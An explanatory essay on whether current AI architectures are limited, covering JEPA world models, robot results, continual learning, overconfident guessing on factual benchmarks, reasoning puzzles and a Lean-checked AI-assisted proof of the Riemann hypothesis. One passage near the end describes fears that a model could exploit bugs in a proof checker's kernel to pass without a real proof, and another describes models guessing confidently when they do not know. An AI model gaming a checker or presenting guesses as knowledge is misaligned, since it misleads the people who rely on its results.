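Without the penalty, the encoder could give every frame the same embedding, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) calls this failure representation collapse. One common penalty pushes the embeddings to spread out in a bell curve in every direction, which they cannot do if they are all identical.

LeCun argues against predicting pixels because much of the world is unpredictable. If you point a camera at the corner of a room, he says, the next frame may depend on whether somebody walks in, which you can't tell from the current frame. Or suppose a white ball on a black background is equally likely to roll left or right. The pixel prediction with the lowest squared error is two grey balls, one on each side, which never happens.

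A language model avoids this problem by giving a probability to every possible next token. Nobody can list every possible next image, since even a grid of 100 by 100 black or white squares has 2^10,000 possibilities. Video generators instead generate one plausible future, which LeCun dismisses as making up details, according to The French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. A JEPA encoder can leave out details it can't predict, such as the exact movement of a tree's leaves, and keep the tree's position.

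This argument is convincing about efficiency but less so about what is possible. A robot could plan by generating several plausible videos and choosing the action with the best outcome. For some purposes the invented details wouldn't matter, but the process would be slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former team at Meta released in 2025, takes about 16 seconds per action, while planning by generating pixels takes about four minutes.

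JEPA also has a weakness, because what is hard to predict may be what matters. For example, a driver has to keep track of a child who might run into the road, even though the child is unpredictable. The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory* describes a paper on a related problem in robot control, where simple next-step prediction fails. The remedy is to also train the model to work out which action led from one state to the next, which forces the encoder to keep information about whatever the actions affect.

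To plan, the system encodes the current view and a picture of the goal, then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted final embedding is as close as possible to the goal's. The robot carries out the first few actions, looks again and makes a new plan. It needs to look again because each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why planning in small steps fails over long periods. Language models have a similar problem with errors, and checking helps them too.

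### Results from AMI Labs and others

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and still had no product in June, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Its research has moved quickly since then. In H-JEPA, Zhang's team stacked several JEPAs, each predicting further ahead than the one below. The top level plans a rough sequence of states, and each state becomes a goal for the level below. This repeats down to the bottom level, which selects the actual movements.

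They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot that has to cross a maze using camera images. A single-level planner succeeded 18% of the time, two levels 39% and three levels 73%, with less computation for planning than the single level needed. A fourth level reduced success to 63%. The upper levels had discarded information about the position of the robot's legs but kept its place in the maze, as LeCun's theory predicts. Three levels did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. The team also used videos of real robots, but only to compare plans offline.

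*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trained a JEPA to propose actions as well as predict their results. The model succeeded on 89.7% of tasks with a lot of contact between objects, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and on 46.2% of long tasks, compared with 10.9%. It also imitated demonstrations about as well as established methods, both in simulation and on physical robots. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) similarly aims to reduce the computation needed for planning by training a network to suggest good actions, so that the planner doesn't have to search from scratch.

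A model that predicts well may still plan poorly. For *LeMario* (2026), Benjamin Bai built a small JEPA from scratch and trained it on the video game Super Mario Bros. It predicted new stretches of the game better than strong baselines and could move Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal, but it couldn't reliably get him over the first big obstacle. This was a hobby project, but H-JEPA's results show the same difficulty with distant goals.

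JEPA is less of a break with current methods than LeCun's advice to stop working on language models suggests. Zhang's team built both the first-level encoder and the predictors from transformers, the same network design that language models use. The new parts are the training objective and the planner. AMI's researchers are also scaling JEPA up. The French Tech Journal reports that one project, RoboJEPA, has reached 8 billion weights, with a claimed scaling law linking compute to planning performance. *Semantic Tube Prediction*, by Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, adds a JEPA-style objective to language models so that they need less data. If that works well, supporters of the scaling hypothesis could reasonably call it an incremental improvement.

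### Cars, factories and homes

LeCun often cites robots and cars as proof that AI doesn't understand the physical world. In July 2026 he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor readings. In October, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, he told an audience in Seoul that there were still no robots that could do a task without training for it and no Level 5 cars. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere and in any conditions that a person could.

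LeCun is right about Level 5, but Waymo already operates at Level 4, carrying paying passengers without a driver within set areas of several American cities. He replies that such cars rely on extensive engineering, including hand-built world models, instead of learning to drive from recordings. If so, their success supports his view that driving needs a world model, but it doesn't show that the model has to be a JEPA. His comparison with a teenager also leaves out the nearly 100,000 hours that a 17-year-old has spent awake before the first driving lesson, although he would say that the teenager's world model comes from those hours.

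His claim that language models are useless with physical signals is now wrong. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Google created the first Gemini Robotics model in 2025 by training its Gemini language model to produce robot movements. General-purpose models can also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had several of them attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

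Neither result comes close to what a household robot would need. At 96%, a robot that packs 500 parts will fail on about 20 of them, and a production line is far more predictable than a kitchen. The Astra trial took place in simulation, where mistakes cause no damage. The nearest evidence about homes comes from the company Physical Intelligence, whose π0.5 model builds on a model trained on images and text. In 2025 it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though not always successfully. None of these results meets LeCun's standard of a ten-year-old who can do an unfamiliar chore at the first attempt.

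JEPA has not met that standard either. V-JEPA 2 was trained on about a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. That is impressively little robot data, but the tasks were simple, and most of AMI's results since then come from simulations. For now, models built from language models have a stronger record on physical tasks, perhaps because companies have spent far more on them.

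### Zahavy's creative leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the lack of physical experience also limits what language models can do in science. He thinks they cannot replace human genius because they can't make the creative leap to a new idea. According to IT之家, he proposes letting AI systems run embodied simulations in virtual environments, so that they develop physical intuition before they derive formulas or write code. He might have in mind the kind of intuition Einstein used. One starting point for general relativity was Einstein's idea that a person falling from a roof would not feel their own weight, which he reached by imagining a physical situation rather than by manipulating equations.

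The proofs of 2026 make it hard to say that language models lack creativity altogether, but those proofs answered questions mathematicians had already asked. A better test of Zahavy's claim would be whether a model can propose a new physical principle that experiments then confirm.

Even if he is right, the solution may not require a new architecture. A language model can already write a physics simulation, run it and read the results, and the model and simulation together count as a current architecture if the term covers whole systems. But reading a table of positions and speeds may not give a model anything like Einstein's sense of falling. If it doesn't, the model would have to learn from simulated experience during training, as JEPA systems and robot models already do.

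## The argument from poor generalisation and the lack of continual learning

Ilya Sutskever thinks models learn too little from their training data. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they do much worse on cases that differ from their training examples. He accepted that a hundredfold increase in scale would change models, but doubted that it would transform them. Because people learn from much less data and make fewer silly mistakes, he thinks there must be a better way to learn that researchers have yet to find.

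He gave no calculation to support the hundredfold prediction, and no company has published a test of it. Models improved a great deal over the following year, but Kaplan attributes recent progress mostly to better algorithms, so the improvement doesn't show what scale alone would have done. It also doesn't confirm Sutskever's view, because he expects a new principle of learning and those algorithms, as far as outsiders know, were refinements of existing methods.

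### Two programming students

Sutskever began with the puzzle of why a model that does so well on hard programming tests can keep switching between the same two bugs. A programmer asks the model to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When the programmer points this out, the model brings back the first.

One explanation Sutskever offered, half seriously, is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other is about how developers choose training tasks. In pretraining they use nearly all the text they can get, so they have little to choose. For reinforcement learning they have to build each practice task and its scoring, and Sutskever suspects they take ideas from the public tests they want the next model to do well on. If the skills don't spread far beyond the practice tasks, the model will score high on the tests but do similar work badly.

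He illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and generate variations on them.

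The comparison describes well what may be going wrong, but it isn't evidence for it. The second student is more talented by construction, because she gets equal results from a hundredth of the practice. She also had years of schooling before her 100 hours. When Patel asked what the equivalent was for a model, Sutskever said only that such students have "it", and that he didn't think pretraining had a human equivalent.

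### What a value function does

A reasoning model may take thousands of steps before it gives an answer. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the system scores only the answer and applies that score to every step, so good steps in a failed attempt count as bad ones. A value function estimates how well an attempt is going while it is still under way, so the system can learn before the attempt ends.

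Richard Sutton's standard method for training one is temporal difference learning. Leaving out some refinements, the rule is

V(now) ← V(now) + α × [reward + V(next) − V(now)]

V is the estimated value of a position, and α sets how far each update moves that estimate. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, captures a piece and then raises its estimate to 70%. There is no reward until the game ends, so the bracket is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. If α is 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises from 0.50 to 0.52. The positive difference also makes the program more likely to choose that capture next time.

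A value function could help a programming model in a similar way. If the model finds after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless, training could immediately discourage the decision to try it. Patel objected that DeepSeek had found value functions hard to learn for reasoning, where a model often has a wrong idea and then recovers. Sutskever expects deep learning to be able to learn them.

Sutskever also suspects that emotions are part of the human value function. He recalled a man whose brain damage had removed his emotions. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever told this story from memory, and the damage may have affected more than the man's emotions. His example of a teenager learning to drive is more convincing. She can tell at once that she is driving badly, without waiting for an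 examiner's score.

A better value function would not close the gap Sutskever describes. He said that a model can learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. He has ideas about what else is missing but would not discuss them, because AI companies no longer share such ideas freely, so nobody outside his company can judge them.

### Whether mathematics shows that people learn better

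Evolution could explain why people learn some things quickly. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so children may inherit a great deal that helps them learn to do both. Sutskever points out that our ancestors didn't need to write software. He infers that if people still learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, they "might have just better machine learning, period".

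This is a reasonable inference, but mathematics and programming draw on language, planning and a sense of quantity and space, all of which are much older. A child who can reuse these abilities starts ahead of a network with random weights, even if both learn by equally good methods. People's reliability at mathematics is also easy to exaggerate. Most adults studied it at school for about ten years and would fail a calculus exam today. Sutskever grants that models are better than the average person at mathematics, but says that people are better at learning it.

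Dario Amodei disputes the comparison between a model's training and a person's lifetime. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, a summary of his February 2026 interview with Patel, he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. On this view, much of the data is used to teach the model what a baby inherits. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a model's weights, so evolution more likely determined how the brain learns and what it tries to predict. He adds that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, whereas a model needs a huge amount of practice even after pretraining.

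Patel's reply is strong, and it supports Sutskever's view that the human advantage is mostly in the method. But it doesn't show that incremental improvements can't reach that method. Sutskever also said that neurons may do more calculation than researchers assume. If they do, part of the human advantage is compute, which companies can buy.

### Learning that stops when training ends

Richard Sutton thinks language models are a dead end because they don't learn from experience. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he described intelligence as acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation. Once people are using it, it gets no signal of whether what it said was right, and an unexpected reply doesn't change its weights, so the update in the formula above never happens.

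The lack of continual learning matters because of what Sutton calls the "big world" hypothesis, that the world is so much larger than any mind that nobody can teach an agent everything in advance. An employee becomes useful by learning what their clients want and how their office works, and none of that is in any training set.

Patel objected that reinforcement learning already gives models a goal, such as finding a correct proof. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules than to finding out how the world behaves. His claim that language models have no goal fits pretraining much better than it fits the training developers now do afterwards. His objection that models stop learning once training ends is harder to answer. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he said "the weights never change". Javed, his former student and the co-founder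 of their company Oak Lab, accepts any amount of pretraining as long as the model can keep learning.

In a June essay, Patel (2025) made the same point with an analogy to teaching the saxophone. A teacher lets a student try once, sends her away at the first mistake and writes notes for the next student, who has never played either. Patel argued that no notes would be good enough to teach the instrument this way. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions became good after he had rewritten several paragraphs, but that improvement was lost by the next session.

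In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he also observed that AI companies were paying for practice tasks to teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job. Patel accepts that it is more efficient to teach a common skill like using a browser once than to teach it again in every office, but he doesn't think this applies to most of what people do at work. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained for that, but laboratories prepare their slides differently, and nobody will build a training programme for each one.

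Some readers thought Patel had misdescribed the problem. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the June essay that people also learn by noticing that something went well and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. In his view, models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree, and both are shrinking. Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter Interconnects that giving models the ability Patel wanted was "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", which could be solved by managing the model's information better.

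People in this debate are partly talking about different things: sample efficiency, transfer and retention. When a clerk learns her company's expenses software, sample efficiency is how few examples she needs, transfer is whether the experience helps her with the stock-control software, and retention is whether she still knows it next month and hasn't forgotten how to send an email. A database has perfect retention and no transfer, while a language model can learn a task from three examples in its prompt and lose it by the next conversation.

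### How much data a skill takes

Patel estimates that leading models train on at least 50,000 times, and perhaps a million times, as many tokens as a person hears and reads by adulthood. If sights and sounds count too, the ratio falls to between about 100 and 10,000.

Larger models learn more from each token, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. Patel calculates from the Chinchilla formula that even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much text to reach the same loss.

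The totals exaggerate the gap in one respect, because a model learns law, medicine and dozens of languages while a person learns a small part of this. If a model covers what a thousand specialists know, 50,000 times as much data as a person gets is only 50 times as much per specialist. Patel's better evidence is therefore how much training it takes to add one more skill. Companies hire hundreds of experts in a field to write examples and marking schemes, and reinforcement learning may then have the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student does a textbook exercise once or twice.

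This inefficiency is often affordable. If a skill costs $10 million to teach and the model uses it in a billion sessions, the cost is one cent a session. It is a bigger problem for skills that nobody can practise in bulk. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel says that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. A thousand copies of a model can work on identical copies of a programming problem, but they can't all try the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would block them. Developers can build imitation websites for that kind of task, but they can't rerun an election a thousand times to find out which speech won it.

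A machine can sometimes make up for scarce experience by simulating more of it. Patel's example is EfficientZero, a game-playing system from 2021. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a person who had practised for the same time, because it simulates dozens of games for every step of the real one. Patel thinks future language models might build their own practice environments in the same way, but a workplace is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

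Models are far more efficient when they learn from their prompts. One test uses Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, could translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. In a 2025 follow-up, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's example sentences from its explanations. They found that nearly all the benefit came from the examples and little from the explanations, which a human student would expect to help most.

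### Whether skills carry over

Sutton told Patel that nothing in current training makes a network generalise well. Training finds some solution to the problems in the data, and he says only the researchers' tinkering favours one that carries over to new problems. Patel pointed out that models had gone from simple sums to Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that if there is only one way to get all the answers right, finding it doesn't count as generalising. That makes his claim hard to test, since he could say the same about almost any success.

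Maggie Huan and colleagues ran something close to Sutskever's comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They trained copies of the same model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitating worked solutions. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other subjects, while the copies trained by imitation often got worse at them. Narrow practice therefore doesn't have to lead to the poor generalisation of Sutskever's first student. But the study measured transfer on other benchmarks, which are very different from the work of a career.

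Transfer also depends on whether a model gets a fact from its prompt or from training. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) invented facts that no model could have seen before. They gave models these facts in the prompt or through further training, then asked questions that required reversing a fact (inferring from "A is more dangerous than B" that B is less dangerous than A) or combining two. Models generally did better with the facts in the prompt. When the researchers had a model write out such inferences and added them to the training data, further training worked much better. The network was the same in each case, so at least some poor transfer comes from the training data rather than the network's design.

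Patel doubts that skills will transfer as widely as AI companies hope. The companies are betting that practice on enough checkable tasks will produce an agent that can start a business or run a campaign. He cites a remark by Amodei that models trained on short stretches of text may get worse when they have to handle long ones. Patel asks why skills would carry over from office exercises to building a company if they don't always carry over from short tasks to long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

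### Keeping what was learned

The simplest way for a model to retain experience would be to never end the session. Patel considers whether six months on the job could fit into a model's context, the text it can draw on at once. One problem is storage, since Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data for every token in its context. A job that produced 30,000 tokens a day would reach 3.75 million tokens after 125 working days. Storing the data for one employee would then take 1.2 terabytes, compared with 0.14 terabytes for the model's weights. Newer designs need less storage per token, but the total still grows every day.

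Notes take up much less room. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun et al., 2025) let models keep a file of useful methods while working through a series of problems. In the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99% after it wrote and saved a short program that solved the puzzles. The model improved through experience with no change to its weights. The notes worked so well because the whole skill fitted into a few lines of code, which isn't true of playing the saxophone or editing a podcast.

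Notes can also omit important information. Patel found that the programming tool Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement they had made together, because its summary of the session had dropped the reason for it. OpenAI describes the same problem in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, saying that a summary might omit why an earlier fix had failed. Astra can keep separate notes and search its older messages for anything missing from them. A model also has to recognise when a note is irrelevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a trial with an unimportant note about an apple, which Claude ignored but the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always mentioned. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027 as models handle them better.

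Patel and Sutton want models to store what they learn in their weights. The largest working example is Cursor's Tab, which suggests edits to programmers. It handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. Cursor reported in 2025 that a version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. But all its users are teaching the same model. Javed told Sequoia Capital that he wants to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it should learn.

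Learning from one person's data is harder. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write out its implications and train on what it had written. The model then answered questions without seeing the passage. When trained on the passage alone, it answered 33.5% correctly. After reinforcement learning taught it to write better training material, it answered 47% correctly. But as it trained on more passages, it did worse on questions about earlier ones.

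Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. It happens because each weight contributes to many skills, so a change that helps with one can damage the others. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured the effect in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) by teaching a model new facts and then testing it on general-knowledge questions. Adjusting all the weights lowered its score by 89%, and a common method that trains only a small set of added weights lowered it by 71%. Their own method, which gave the network a large bank of memory slots and changed only the few most relevant to each new fact, lowered the score by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

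How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation for the same gain on a new task, because it changed the model's existing behaviour less. Patel is hopeful about a related method, on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, there are in effect two versions of the model, one with the whole session in its context and one without. Training adjusts the second version until its predictions on new work are similar to those of the first. This needs no automatic check of the answers, and it gives a training signal at every token instead of one score at the end. He imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might work with a model for a week and then approve the lessons for it to keep.

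Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning speed, so that most barely change, and would keep adding fresh random units through a method called continual backpropagation. The published evidence for that method concerns networks' gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in a row. Ordinary networks' accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation prevented the decline, but the experiment didn't test whether the networks remembered old tasks. Javed also says that the full approach would require training a new language model from scratch, which nobody has yet shown to work.

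Researchers at Anthropic have been more optimistic about the existing approach. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Amodei's view that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and a prediction by his colleague Sholto Douglas that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Models' notes improved that year, but no leading model appeared that could learn a lasting skill from one user's corrections, as Patel's editors do.

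### Confident guesses

Some failures that look like limits of language models depend heavily on how developers train them. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), of Artificial Analysis, asked models thousands of factual questions and recorded what they did when they didn't know the answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The rate is close to 100% for a model that always guesses and zero for one that always admits ignorance.

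In the firm's results from October and November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% at high effort, and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%.

The way most tests are scored helps explain why models guess. If a right answer scores one point and any other response scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" gains nothing. Jackson and colleagues argue that training models to do well on such tests encourages overconfidence. Their own test subtracts a point for a wrong answer, so the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing raises the average score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

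The guessing rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. OpenAI doesn't publish its designs in full, so a design change might have contributed. But Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort. That difference came from a setting on a single model, so frequent guessing can't be an unavoidable result of the architecture.

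But a low rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly. In an earlier round, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12 questions in 100 wrongly, more than half of the 21 it doesn't get right. A model that answered only 20 questions in 100 correctly and guessed wrongly on 4% of the rest would make about three mistakes but leave 77 questions unanswered.

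The other failures in this dispute are harder to blame on training choices alone. Shenfeld's team showed that forgetting depends on the training method, but it also depends on the network, since Lin's team reduced it by adding memory slots. Poor sample efficiency is the best candidate for a limit that the leading models share. They differ widely in how often they guess, but none has been shown to learn lasting skills from as few examples as a person needs.

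## Reasoning, symbols and the mathematical proofs of 2026

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades, thinks their main weakness is reasoning. In Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he described deep learning as a technique for recognising patterns that works well when a rough answer will do and the case resembles the training data, as when a phone finds an old photograph of a rabbit. On unusual cases it can fail absurdly. One system labelled an apple as an iPod because a piece of paper in front of it had "iPod" written on it. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

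Marcus concluded that networks alone would never be reliable enough, and that AI also needs explicit symbols and rules.

### Symbolic and hybrid systems

A symbol is a code that stands for something, and a symbolic program applies fixed rules to symbols. Given the equation x = y + 2 and a y of 12, the program replaces y with 12, adds 2 and gets 14. It does the same if y is 7,403,921,556, because the rule covers every number, even one nobody has tried before. A neural network that has learned addition from examples has no such guarantee. It may correctly answer every sum that resembles its training data but make mistakes on longer ones.

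But the symbolic program can't use "Anna is two years older than Ben, who is 12" until someone turns the sentence into equations. In a hybrid system, a neural network translates the sentence into x = y + 2 and y = 12, and a symbolic program solves the equations.

Marcus's best real example of a hybrid system was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its networks suggested promising moves and judged positions, while a conventional search program followed sequences of moves through the rules of the game. Neither part would have been good enough alone. He also cited a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by about three to one. He wanted hybrids partly because symbols suit formal verification, in which a computer checks that a design or an argument is correct, and this reason became much more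 important in 2026.

In Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning replied that many deep-learning researchers think networks already manipulate symbols. On this view, a network can learn to do so from data, without built-in rules. Later reasoning models made the reply more plausible, since they write out their working in words and equations. But unlike a symbolic program's steps, their lines aren't forced to follow from one another.

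### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested how well reasoning models solve four puzzles as the puzzles grow but their rules stay the same (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., *The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). In one, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is seven for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and getting actors and their agents across a river in a small boat without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

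Shojaee's team gave each model 25 attempts at every puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary one. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help, which is perhaps the most damaging result, because a person could solve the puzzles by patiently following the same instructions.

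The suddenness of the collapse is less surprising than it looks, because uncorrected mistakes build up as in LeCun's formula. Suppose a model makes each Hanoi move correctly 99.5% of the time and never notices a mistake:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

The model's skill at a single move is the same in every row. A steep fall in the score therefore shows that the model isn't catching its errors, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped reasoning at some critical size.

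The best-known reply was Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. One of its criticisms is correct. For more than three pairs of actors and agents, the Apple team used a boat that holds three people, but with six or more pairs the puzzle then has no solution, so models should not be faulted for failing to solve it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves, so the impossible cases explain only part of the result.

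Lawsen's other main criticism is that the test could not separate "reasoning from typing", because a model might know how to solve the puzzle but be unable to write out thousands of moves. This explains the failures on the largest towers, since at about ten tokens per move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, which is more than the limit. But the models were already failing at ten disks, which need only about 10,000. The *Comment* also reports that several models, when asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, wrote a correct one. This is good evidence that they understood the puzzle. It also partly supports Marcus, since the program that carries out the moves is symbolic.

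In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus stood by Apple's paper. He wrote that models do well on familiar problems but that "on anything else they are suspect", and he quoted a software engineer who called them "decent solvers of already solved problems". The obvious test of that description is to give a model a famous unsolved problem.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

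On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it using an estimate of the number of primes up to n, which treats each number x as having a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. The hypothesis is that the true count never differs from this estimate by much more than √n. For n = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of about 130, well below √n, which is 1,000.

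AI had been getting closer for months. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had found a new related result while trying. By October, AI had proved a weaker version, which limits the error to roughly n^(7/8) instead of n^(1/2). For primes up to 10^24, that is an error of about 10^21 instead of 10^12.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints much of Alpöge's account of who did what. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts solutions by building a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each zero occurs ten times, there are at most ten different zeros. Whole numbers have no obvious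 equivalent of a repeated zero, which makes the method difficult to adapt to them.

Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. He and Claude then looked for a substitute for repeated zeros in a chain of "theta lifts", an operation from advanced number theory. Claude suggested making the chain √X links long when counting primes up to X, which means a million links for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude made dozens of contributions that left him in awe, and that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

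Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result OpenAI had announced, and ends on 16 November. The proof therefore drew on OpenAI's AI as well as on Claude and Alpöge. Alpöge's employer has an interest in crediting Claude, but few mathematicians would readily give up their own share of the credit for this result.

### How mathematicians checked 17 million lines

Alpöge published the proof as a library of about 17 million lines for the proof checker Lean. In ordinary mathematical language, it would fill some 250,000 pages, so no one could referee it in the usual way. The library builds on Mathlib, a collection of more than two million lines of mathematics that people have written in Lean over many years.

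The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The communities first had to make sure that the code stated the right theorem, which is easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The code's statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined carefully, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

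Dozens of people also compiled the code without errors, and several independent checkers accepted the resulting proof. The extra checkers guarded against bugs in Lean's kernel, the small central program that decides whether a proof is valid. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI had become very good at finding such bugs that year, and that people feared a model might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. He had not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. He had still built a checker with a formal proof, based on ordinary set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

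Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and reported them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently of Lean's, checked all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas on which the results depend and found no errors.

That figure helps explain why Apple's puzzles and the Riemann proof gave such different results. A model that got each of nearly 1.5 million statements right 99.99% of the time would almost certainly fail without checks, but with a checker that catches every mistake, it would have to redo only about 150 of them. Claude's success therefore shows that an argument's length is not a barrier when something catches the errors, but not how long an argument Claude could get right without help.

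### The October papers and VP ≠ VNP

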